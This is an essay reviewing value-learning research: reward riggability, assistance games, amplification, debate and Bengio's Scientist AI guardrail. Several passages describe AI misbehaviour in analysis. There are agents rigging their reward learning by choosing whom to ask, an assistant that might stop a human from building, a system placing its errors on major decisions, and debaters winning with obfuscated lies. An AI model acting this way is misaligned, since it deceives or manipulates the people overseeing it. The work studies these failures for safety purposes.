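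Daniel Dewey, who had proposed the value learner without a reward signal in 2011, published his own assessment of MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent design" in 2017, while working for Open Philanthropy. He thought well of MIRI's staff, but thought it unlikely that their results would apply to the AI systems developers eventually built. He also noted that few AI researchers outside MIRI advocated the work, and he expected more from research on machines that learn from people how to reason.

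MIRI's researchers replied that they wanted to become less confused about how reasoning and goals work, so that whoever built an advanced AI would understand what they were building. They were not trying to write a blueprint for one. This aim is reasonable, but it makes progress hard to judge from outside, because the researchers have to persuade other people that their new concepts are useful, whereas a chess theorist can point to a program that plays better.

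Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had very favourably reviewed one of its results, logical induction. This is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It is computable but far too slow to use. The review was evidence that the mathematics was good, but Dewey's main doubt was whether such mathematics would ever apply to a real system.

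MIRI announced in 2020 that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. This is weaker evidence against unbounded analysis than it may appear, because that programme was a newer one that included a good deal of engineering, and MIRI kept most of it private.

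## How can a result about an ideal learner be carried over to a real one?

Steiner's *New year, new research agenda post* proposes using an ideal learner to find out what we want, then designing machine learning systems that meet those wants instead of approximating the learner's algorithm. In the example of Sam the smoker, an approximation of Steiner's sketch would generate as many models of Sam as the budget allowed and revise the scoring rules round by round. A designer who followed Steiner's advice would keep only the want that emerged from the sketch, that Sam should have a say in which of his habits count as addictions. A settings page and a few well-timed questions might be enough to meet it.

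In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian also believed that designs for perfect reasoning may be poor starting points for a program that has to do well on a real machine, though they called this belief unproven. A program that reasons perfectly but slowly might take 10^50 times too long to find the right chess move. *The End of Decision Theory* similarly argues that ideal deciders help explain how real people behave, but that we shouldn't copy them, because much of what they do makes sense only given how they differ from us. For example, a real learner needs to keep notes and stop thinking early, which an ideal learner has no reason to do.

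Designers can use an ideal to judge practical proposals before the ideal is finished. Steiner's example is Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, in which the AI hands some decisions to its human supervisors. This works only if the supervisors never fall into a trap, a situation that does permanent harm. Anyone who has concluded that a value learner must allow for human error can see this flaw before running the design. Steiner also expects the idealised work to suggest new experiments on existing models. In December 2023, Steiner published a review of methods for estimating the uncertainty of neural networks. A learner would need such estimates to be cautious where its models of a person disagree.

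He writes that it is "actually pretty easy" to turn conceptual progress into some practical benefit. But he doubts his own account of this step, and suspects he could improve it if he better understood how conceptual and practical progress affect each other. I find his doubt more convincing than his optimism. His advice gives engineers something to aim at, but it doesn't tell them how much of a result about an ideal learner still holds when computing power and data are limited, which depends on the kind of result.

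### Four kinds of result

I sort the results of idealised work into impossibilities, requirements, limiting behaviours and existence proofs. This classification is my own, as Steiner does not give one.

An impossibility result carries over to a real learner as long as its assumptions still hold. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner failed even with Ruth's complete policy and unlimited computing power. A real learner sees only part of the policy and has limited computing power, so it will fail too unless its designer restricts the set of planners. That restriction is a normative assumption, which the designer must defend.

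Other negative results depend on unlimited computing itself. Perfect reasoners who play a fixed number of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma always betray each other. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round, so both players betray then. Cooperating in the round before therefore earns nothing, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. But Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem that players with limited memory can mostly cooperate, as long as each has fewer internal states than an exponential function of the number of rounds. The result for perfect reasoners therefore doesn't carry over to these players.

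A requirement becomes a test for designs. Dewey's learner could profit from asking Ruth a leading question if its rule for interpreting her answer was careless. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this complaint into two exact conditions. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change:

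$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $h$ is the complete history and $\mu$ is a possible environment. The agent's actions affect how much it finds out about $\mu$, but not which reward function belongs to each $\mu$. The weaker condition, unriggability, requires the average of the reward functions the agent might learn to be the same whatever policy it follows.

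In one example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent, whose answer decides it. Becoming a banker is worth 10 and becoming a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing the parent, so the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the choice of parent makes no difference on average. The process is then unriggable, but the child can still influence it, because the choice of parent decides the outcome whenever the parents disagree. The process is uninfluenceable only if the parents are certain to agree.

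Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, it gave the banker's reward function a weight of one half, so going straight for the money scored 4.9 by its own estimate and −0.1 by the correct reward function. In another version, the agent walked over to the mother to ask a question whose answer it could already predict. A tester can check whether a real assistant avoids questions whose answers would make its job harder, and whether it asks questions when it already knows the answers.

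One remedy is to define the goal as whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her, whether or not it goes. With this goal, the agent whose parents both favour medicine fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. People who want to keep correcting their assistant may therefore have to accept a process that is only nearly unriggable.

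Some results about ideal learners describe the limit a process would approach as its resources grow, which gives designers a target for training. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, plans to use such results in the research agenda it explained in May 2025. It calls them asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a process will meet some specification given enough training time, network capacity and good human data. The team wants separate evidence that real training approaches the limit.

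Its main example is debate, a training game whose designers want honest and accurate answers to be the winning strategy. A developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well enough.
- The systems will behave similarly after release.
- Being right most of the time is safe enough.

A proof about ideal play supports only the claim about what the game rewards, and even that support can fail on real computers. In some debate games, a dishonest player can quickly construct an argument that an honest player would need exponentially long to refute. If the dishonest player needs $n^2$ steps and the honest one $2^n$, then for $n = 60$ they need 3,600 and about 10^18 steps. The proof doesn't reveal this problem because it assumes unlimited computing power, which would let the honest player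 find the flaw.

The fourth claim also matters because these guarantees usually allow a small error rate. Suppose a household assistant makes 50 decisions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, which is a mistake every 20 days. If the mistakes are random, most will affect minor decisions, such as how much milk to buy. A system that could choose when to be wrong might make its mistakes on major decisions, such as those about the mortgage, without exceeding the same error rate.

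*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks whether a method for learning from people's ratings or behaviour would end up with a good reward function if it ran forever, and if not, which errors would remain. More training will not remove those errors, so designers should look for them before they adopt the method's long-run result as a target.

An existence proof shows that a machine could do a job in principle, which refutes claims like Poe's that no machine could play chess. By itself, it gives no reason to think that a program for a real machine exists or that anyone could find it. Shannon's description of a perfect chess player helped engineers because he also sketched a version that could run. A value learner that exists only as a definition still needs a practical version of this kind.

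### Steiner's game

Steiner describes his procedure as a game that anyone can play, and says that it would probably benefit from playtesting. A player describes a promising value learning scheme in detail and lists its "miracles", or unsolved steps. There are five possible moves for each miracle:

- Write down a logical solution.
- Find a machine learning solution.
- Make the miracle clearer or easier by asking why anyone wanted it.
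- Show that it is impossible, and start thinking about what to ask for instead.
- Break it into smaller miracles.

After any progress, the player has a slightly different scheme and a new list, and the game starts again. Steiner admits that the steps are still big, especially the first, which is to think of a promising solution to the whole problem.

A player can easily claim the machine learning move too early. johnswentworth observes that standard tools exist for almost any prediction problem with a given dataset. The hard part is usually turning the real objective into such a problem and collecting the data. Using machine learning to replace a miracle therefore counts as progress only if the player can say what the system should predict and which data contain the answer.

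### An assistant for one household

Suppose that Ruth now lives with Sam and her teenage daughter Nina, and that an assistant reads their shared calendar, purchases and conversations at home. It infers a list of priorities with a weight for each, such as how much money an evening together is worth, and uses the weights to decide what to book, what to buy and when to send reminders. In the first draft of its design, the assistant looks for the weights that best explain the records and then picks the plan with the highest weighted total. This draft depends on at least seven things that are impossible in practice.

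| The assistant must... | What would help | A first move |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all possible sets of weights | More computing | Improve a guess in small steps |
| Find the best plan for the week | More computing | Use an ordinary scheduling program |
| Know whose choice each record shows | Better data | Ask the buyer to confirm |
| Learn about options that nobody took | Better data | Record what people turn down |
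| Tell a lapse from a preference | A decision about values | Let people say how to read their own habits |
| Combine three people's priorities | A decision about values | Keep three lists and an agreed rule |
| Know when to act without asking | A decision about values | Set a limit for each type of action |

With 20 priorities and ten possible weights for each, there are 10^20 sets of weights. Checking a million a second would take about three million years. Faster computers and better search methods help here, because everyone agrees what the search is for. They also help with finding the weekly plan, once the weights are right.

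No amount of searching will reveal that Ruth's card paid for Sam's cigarettes, or that she turned down a dinner invitation that never reached the calendar. Calendar clashes are especially informative. If Ruth moved a meeting to hear Nina play in a concert, that shows more about her priorities than an entry that clashed with nothing. *PEARL* (2026) discusses assistants that settle such clashes and are meant to infer a person's priorities from past decisions and adapt as those priorities change.

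An assistant can lose evidence that it once had. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, wrote 541 test cases in which the records about an invented person conflict and don't support a single answer. They turned the records into long conversation histories and gave these to four memory systems. The best system preserved the whole conflict in 92 per cent of cases and the worst in 46 per cent. For example, a system might remember that Sam likes quiet restaurants but forget that he said so about business lunches.

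Some of the tasks an ideal learner is assumed to do perfectly need to be split into separate problems for a real one. Suppose Sam has joined a gym three times in two years and stopped going each time. To learn how much he values exercise, a system needs good data, but it also needs to recognise when the data leave the answer uncertain. More records might show what makes him stop. But when Yang and colleagues tested five language models, habits that kept changing were the hardest cases even with complete records. The models scored between 10 and 11 out of 20 on average, compared with about 15 when a preference simply depended on the context. They could recount the history accurately but often failed to treat it as a reason for doubt. A fixed rule such as "the latest record wins" has the same problem, since it gives a definite answer every time.

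*Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without being told to, points out that a person may have no fixed preference. An assistant could recognise this when an ambiguity remains after long observation. The weight the designer asked for may therefore not exist, so the designer should ask for something else. The assistant could suggest one month at the gym instead of a year. Choosing whether to side with the Sam who joins or the Sam who stops requires a judgement about values.

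The cigarettes need the same kind of decision, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. So does any conflict between the three people. *Vision* suggests storing each person's preferences separately from the procedure for reconciling them. The assistant can then point out a disagreement, suggest a compromise that is easy to reverse, or follow a rule the household has agreed on. Storing them separately seems much better than using a single average, which would hide that Nina loses every week. It also lets the household change the rule without reteaching the assistant everything.

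*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) treats how much control a user keeps as a preference in its own right, giving the example "Always ask before purchases over $50". Asking why a user wants such a rule may improve it. If the reason is that some mistakes are hard to undo, the rule should perhaps depend on whether the shop gives refunds as well as on the price.

After one round of the game, the assistant keeps three separate lists, asks about conflicts and follows an agreed rule. It still has to pass the test for influence, so if Sam's idea of a good weekend is easier to arrange than Ruth's, the assistant must not gain by asking only Sam. Getting agreement on the household rule without giving the most influence to whoever installed the assistant is a new miracle.

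### Signs that a transfer has failed

Sorting the miracles lets designers make predictions they can check. If a miracle needs only more computing power, a longer search should produce plans the household likes better. If the assistant's scores rise while Ruth, Sam and Nina grow less satisfied, the problem is in the weights. If a miracle needs better data, new records should reduce the disagreement between rival explanations. If the disagreement persists, the designers may have mistaken a decision about values for a gap in the records. If the family changes its rule but the assistant acts as before, the rule was never controlling its behaviour.

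Satisfied users are weak evidence on their own that an assistant has learned their values. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) tested home assistants on simulated users, built from 50 base characters with four versions of each. The versions differed only in whether the user cared more about comfort or about running the air conditioning less, and in whether the user volunteered details or waited to be asked. The assistants did not serve the two priorities equally well. An assistant that always keeps the house cool will seem to have learned the values of people who like it cool, until someone tests it on otherwise identical people who would rather save electricity.

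Comparing the learned weights with the true ones can also mislead. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* notes that two reward functions can be numerically very close and still imply opposite preferences. If visiting Ruth's mother has a true weight of 0.01 and the assistant learns −0.01, the error is tiny, but the assistant will avoid every visit that has no other benefit. Designers should therefore measure errors by the choices they lead to.

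The same agenda includes the question of how far a learned reward function goes wrong when the assumptions about people are slightly wrong. Designers could test this on artificial households whose priorities they know and whose members make slightly different mistakes from the ones the assistant expects. If a small difference in how Sam weighs the future moves exercise from the top to the bottom of the priorities the assistant infers for him, a guarantee for a learner with the correct planner does not protect this household.

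Steiner says that promising experimental results should increase confidence in his agenda, and that practical difficulties teach researchers something. An experiment that turns out never to have had a chance of success should reduce confidence. The household assistant would be such an experiment if its designers could never have said which records would show that it respected Sam's view of his own habits.

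## Which idealised learners have been turned into working systems?

Three kinds of idealised learner have led to methods for training real systems. Work on assistance games has got furthest, producing an assistant that helped people build houses in a computer game. Christiano's idea of a person consulting copies of herself led to iterated amplification and debate, which are supported by strong theorems but have been tested mostly in small experiments. Ideal Bayesian prediction is the model for Scientist AI, which so far consists mainly of a design and a safety argument.

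### Building a house from someone else's blueprint

In an assistance game, a human and a machine share a reward that depends on a goal only the human knows. Researchers had solved such games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) attempted one with more than 10^400 possible goals in *AssistanceZero*.

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. The building site is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. The human player sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant does not. Both can move around, place blocks and break them. They each gain 1 point for every block that brings the site closer to the blueprint and lose 1 point for every mistake. They cannot talk, so the assistant has to work out the house from what the human builds.

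An exact solution would keep a probability for every possible house and update all of them after each action, which is impossible with 10^400 houses. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no explicit predictions of the goal. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because early in training it knew nothing about the house and placed most blocks wrongly, so it learned to stop placing them. After much tuning, the best version built 7 per cent of the house. That version was rewarded only for its own actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might earn more reward by keeping the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

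AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules of the game, including what counts as winning. The assistant isn't given the blueprint or the human's next action, so its network has to predict both. For each of the 1,100 places in the house, the network gives a probability for each of the ten block types. This takes 11,000 numbers, instead of one for each of the 10^400 possible houses.

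If the network gives a 70 per cent chance that the blueprint has wood in a certain place, placing wood there has an expected reward of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. At 40 per cent, the expected reward would be −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait until the human had built more. To look further ahead, the search tries an action, samples a likely response from the human, estimates the reward from the predicted blueprint, and continues from there. It repeats this many times and favours the actions that turn out best. The network then learns to suggest those actions directly. After training, the assistant did just as well without search, building 27 per cent of the house either way.

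Replacing exact planning in this way takes much less computation but loses some information. The network predicts each place separately, so it cannot directly represent the belief that two windows are either both glass or both wood, though it can correct its prediction for the second window after observing the first.

### Which human does the assistant expect?

The assistant also needs a model of the human, which corresponds to the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions, and compared eight models of how people build.

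Two of the models were trained with reinforcement learning and built almost as efficiently as possible. After ten minutes they had finished 99 or 100 per cent of the house, while real people had finished 80 per cent, and they were poor at predicting what people would do next. Models that imitated the recordings predicted people much better, but their small errors accumulated, and the best-predicting one had finished only 41 per cent after ten minutes. The chosen model, piKL, starts with actions proposed by an imitation model and searches among them for those that earn more reward. It finished 75 per cent in ten minutes and predicted people almost as well as the best imitation model.

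Assistants trained with the two efficient models did worst when Laidlaw and colleagues paired them with the other models. This experiment supports the worry about assuming that people are rational or nearly so, at least in a game where everyone's goal is known.

They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation. One learned to predict a builder's next action without access to the blueprint, and acted only when it was confident, like a code-completion program. The other received further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. The table shows the results with the piKL model as the human player, in houses that were not used in the assistants' training.

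| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then built a house in four conditions: alone, with the assistant that imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human. The order varied because people get faster when they build the same house again. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong blocks itself.

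The study had only sixteen participants, and its comparison leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to that method, but explain that the method is hard to apply to this game because a rater would have to say whether a single step to the left was better than a step up.

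The experiment keeps the shared reward and the assistant's uncertainty about it. It drops the part of the theory in which the human adapts to the assistant and chooses actions that teach, because AssistanceZero learns the best response to a fixed human model. More importantly for value learning, the researchers could fit the human model because they had given every player the blueprint and so knew which blocks were mistakes. Nobody has a comparable record of everything Ruth values, so this method of finding the planner can't be used for her values as a whole.

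### Work on assistance games since then

Three papers from 2026 deal with parts of the game that AssistanceZero simplified. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) restores teaching, in which the human chooses actions partly to show the assistant her goal. Suppose Ruth wants to build either a tower or a wall. Whichever she wants, her first block could equally well go on the left or the right, so an observer who assumes she is only being efficient learns nothing from her choice. But if she knows that the assistant will interpret her choice as a signal, she can use the left for a tower and the right for a wall, and the assistant can infer her goal after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which this reasoning reveals the goal in one step, so the rest of the game can be solved exactly. They tested the approach on a simple block-building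 task.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated interactions in which a human acts on private information and an assistant responds. It gives efficient algorithms by which both can learn near-optimal policies. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to language models that must decide whether to ask what a user meant. As in the example of Ruth and the bus, the assistant weighs the value of an answer against the drawbacks of asking. For realism, the assistant's model of the user differs from the program that simulates the user, so the assistant has to work with a somewhat inaccurate model.

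A more basic criticism is that a person may have no utility function for the assistant to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. Suppose Ruth cannot choose between a job abroad and staying near her mother. If the two had equal utility, an extra pound a year would make her choose the job. It probably would not, which suggests that she isn't comparing two numbers.

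A defender can reply that an assistant needs a utility function only for its current task. A player with a blueprint has a definite goal, and someone who wants a program to pass certain tests more or less has one too. I think this reply succeeds for narrow value learning, but it does not help an ambitious learner, which would have to advise Ruth about her mother.

### Iterated amplification

HCH, the definition in which Ruth answers questions with the help of a machine that imitates her doing the same, became a training method through a simple change. A trained model takes the place of the perfect imitation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes $\text{Amp}(M)$ for a human answering a question with access to a model $M$. Training then repeats one step:

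$$M_{k+1} \approx \text{Amp}(M_k)$$

The next model learns to imitate the human assisted by the current model. If the imitation were perfect and the process converged, the result would satisfy $M = \text{Amp}(M)$, the equation that defines HCH.

Suppose Ruth can add only two numbers at a time. In the first round, the model learns from her how to add pairs. In the second, she receives a list of four numbers, splits it in half, asks the model for the sum of each half and adds the two answers. The model then learns to add four numbers directly. After ten rounds it can add 1,024 numbers, although Ruth has never done more than one addition per question. If she had consulted copies of herself instead of the model, the full tree of copies would have needed 1,023 additions for every such list.

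*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested this idea on algorithmic problems and reported that it could learn complex behaviour efficiently. The training signal for a hard problem comes entirely from combining answers to easier ones, with no external reward. This is useful when nobody can check the final answer, but it means that nothing outside the loop corrects a mistake. If the model learned in the first round that 2 + 2 is 5, Ruth would use that answer in the second. The loop worked on algorithmic problems, which divide neatly into parts, but a question such as whether Ruth should move to another city may not divide in the same way.

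### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judges which of them said the most true and useful things. Each model tries to expose the other's mistakes, and one's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the models, called Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point on which the argument ends, rather than compare everything about the two places.

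During training, the models play against each other and learn whatever wins. Because human verdicts are expensive, another model can learn to predict them and judge most of the debates. After training, a user can ask for an answer without holding a debate. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

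Their main theoretical result says how much a limited judge could learn from perfect debaters. Let $H$ be a judge who can check a statement in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows like a fixed power of the statement's length and not exponentially. Alone, the judge can answer only the questions in the class P, those that can be worked out that quickly. If one model proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the pair can deal with the class NP. With two models, Alice wins a debate about the question $q$ if

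$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob says, she has a reply, and so on, until the judge agrees with her. Irving and colleagues show that, if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Shannon's complete tree of moves would show which side wins such a game with perfect play. A single game between two perfect players would show the same thing, and the judge would only need to know the rules.

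Counting prime numbers shows why the judge needs to do so little work. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, with 97 in the first half of the range and 75 in the second. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. Her figures for the two halves must add up to 173, so at least one of them is false, and Bob says which. She then has to divide that half in the same way. After ten steps a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The ten-level tree that Christiano and cousin_it discussed needed more than a billion people, but a debate about it would follow a single path through the tree.

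*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also counts how many times the judge has to consult the debate. For any problem that debate can decide, this number need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of consultations. This matters because the judge's time is likely to be the most expensive part if the judge is a person.

Irving and colleagues call the results from complexity theory "analogies only", since no practical learning algorithm will solve every problem in PSPACE. In their much simpler experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and the debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. These are large gains, but the debaters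 could not lie about what a pixel looked like. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the evidence it reveals can't be false, and an argument about Ruth's values would contain very little evidence of that kind.

Most later experiments have used language models as both debaters and judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that these experiments show some signs that debate leads to more accurate verdicts on standard datasets. Using a model as the judge makes the experiments cheaper, but it replaces the human judgement that the theory takes as its standard.

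### When nobody can find the mistake

In the debate about primes, Bob had to know which half of the range Alice was lying about. For numbers up to 1,000 bits long, the debate would need only 1,000 steps, but the best known way to count the primes would take about 2^500 steps, which is possible for a perfect debater but not for a real one.

A dishonest debater can use this deliberately. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the claim is false. But Alice supports it by dividing the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claiming that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob would have to find the factor to say which. Nobody knows how to do that quickly, and much of modern cryptography relies on this. Alice therefore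 wins, even though both debaters know her argument contains a mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, instead of dividing claims into smaller ones. An honest debater can then always win without vastly more computing power than the opponent. The drawback is that the argument can be very long. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a model that had written a large program would have to document how and why every part works, and have an answer ready for any plausible criticism.

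In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, now says how likely the various combinations of true and false claims are instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right, and loses if she is wrong. The protocol tests Bob's probabilities against the ones he gives for the next set of smaller claims, except in the last round, when it tests them against human judgement.

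In the example of the factors, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a probability of 0.9, and gives Alice's conclusion, which needs all ten, a probability of 0. If Alice says that 0.9 is too low for one of the claims, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average she gets

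$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

Alice can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the mistake is, but the point of her argument was that nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with not much more effort than Alice, can always find probabilities that she cannot usefully distinguish from the truth.

An honest Alice has a harder task, because Bob can also give low probabilities to true claims. The protocol therefore accepts only stable arguments. An argument has stability $\rho$ if its conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each part is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, overturning the majority means overturning 50 of the 200, a quarter of them, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be right has a $\rho$ of 10, since ten separate 1 per cent chances of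 error can add up to 10 per cent. If every argument for a true claim is too unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, and think people should distrust arguments that depend on many vague judgements all being exactly right.

The theorem also has practical drawbacks. An honest Alice can count on an average payoff of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With three levels, this is 1/256 when $\rho$ is 4 and 1/10,000 when $\rho$ is 10, which would be a weak training signal. Bob's effort grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each round. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

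In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability in the wrong way. The three authors who found the error also repaired it. Unlike Hutter's result about Pareto optimality, the theorem concerns a protocol that people could run, but so far the work consists of mathematics and recommendations for experiments. In theory, it is a good answer to the obfuscated arguments problem. The protocol still assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, so it would not detect a mistake that Ruth would make at that level.

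### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio proposes building a system that predicts but does not act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced this idea as Scientist AI, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give the fullest argument for the proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

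Like Solomonoff induction, the Predictor starts with a prior and should end up with the posterior, the probabilities that the evidence supports. Its hypotheses are true-or-false statements in ordinary language, rather than computer programs as in Solomonoff induction. Calculating the posterior exactly is impractical, so a neural network approximates it.

The data go through a preliminary step called contextualisation. If Ruth says that she doesn't mind missing the bus, this step records that she said so, to whom and when, rather than recording as fact that she doesn't mind. Only things like proofs and direct measurements, such as the alarm clock's log, are recorded as plain facts. The Predictor then has to explain why people say what they say. A model that instead learned to continue Ruth's sentences might pick up her habit of making excuses, along with other human drives such as self-preservation.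 Bengio and colleagues believe that this kind of imitation is one source of the unwanted goals in present systems.

A second component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved statements that could account for what was observed. For every recorded claim, one of these must be that the claim is true. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities fit the records and one another. Suppose the question is whether Ruth will complain about the bus today, and the Explainer suggests that she minds missing it. The network gives this a probability of 0.6, and thinks she would complain half the time if she minds and a tenth of the time if she doesn't. The probability of a complaint should then be

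$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

If the network gives 0.7 when asked directly, its answers conflict, and the training objective penalises the conflict.

The training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its predictions, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. Dewey's learner could raise its expected utility by asking Ruth a leading question, but the Predictor would gain nothing from influencing her, because it trains on a fixed set of data. It can still predict what would happen if somebody asked her the question.

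### What caution is supposed to guarantee

When the evidence leaves two explanations open, a good approximation to the posterior should not be confident in either. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, the Predictor will almost never be very confident when the ideal posterior is uncertain. The Predictor can still be wrong, because the ideal posterior can itself be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad.

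The caution matters most when the Predictor acts as a guardrail for other systems. Before a system gives an answer or takes an action, the Predictor estimates how likely a specified harm is with and without it. It compares the two estimates in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If withholding an answer leaves a risk of 0.1 per cent and giving it raises the risk to 1 per cent, the difference is about 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch and may do so only if the predicted risks are within preset limits.

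A network that has not finished learning might be dangerous in a way that its training error does not reveal. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones at any one level of training error. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the factor by which training could make them more common. If the share were one in 10^12 and training could make dangerous Predictors 1,000 times as common, the probability of training producing one would be at most one in a billion.

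These figures are invented, and how useful the bound is depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because they consider only harms that need many coordinated errors. If a disaster required 40 wrong safety verdicts, and a random Predictor gave each of them half the time, about one Predictor in 10^12 would give all 40. But this calculation treats the errors as independent, and a single false belief could cause all 40. They reply that nothing in training should favour a harmful pattern of errors, since the consequences of those errors don't affect training. They also leave out ordinary mistakes that come from too little data or computing. The proof also assumes that the ideal posterior is safe when used with the guardrail, so it does not rule out a posterior that gives too much weight to a manipulative hypothesis, as in the argument about the malign universal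 prior.

The best-known objection is that a machine's answers may not reflect what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which is not specifically about Scientist AI, distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes). Rewarding true answers in training may still produce an agent that is dishonest in new situations. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must put its reasons into words, and that those reasons must improve the predictions. A hidden goal would then either show up in the explanations or make the probabilities inconsistent. They admit that beliefs the network can't express in language could escape this test, but say their bound doesn't require a full solution.

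Even a perfectly honest Predictor would not settle what Ruth values, because the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified would remain. Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the system would find the truth about contested moral claims, and the system's guardrail needs people to say what counts as harm. Guarding against harms that people have specified is a more modest aim than learning a utility function, and probably a more achievable one.

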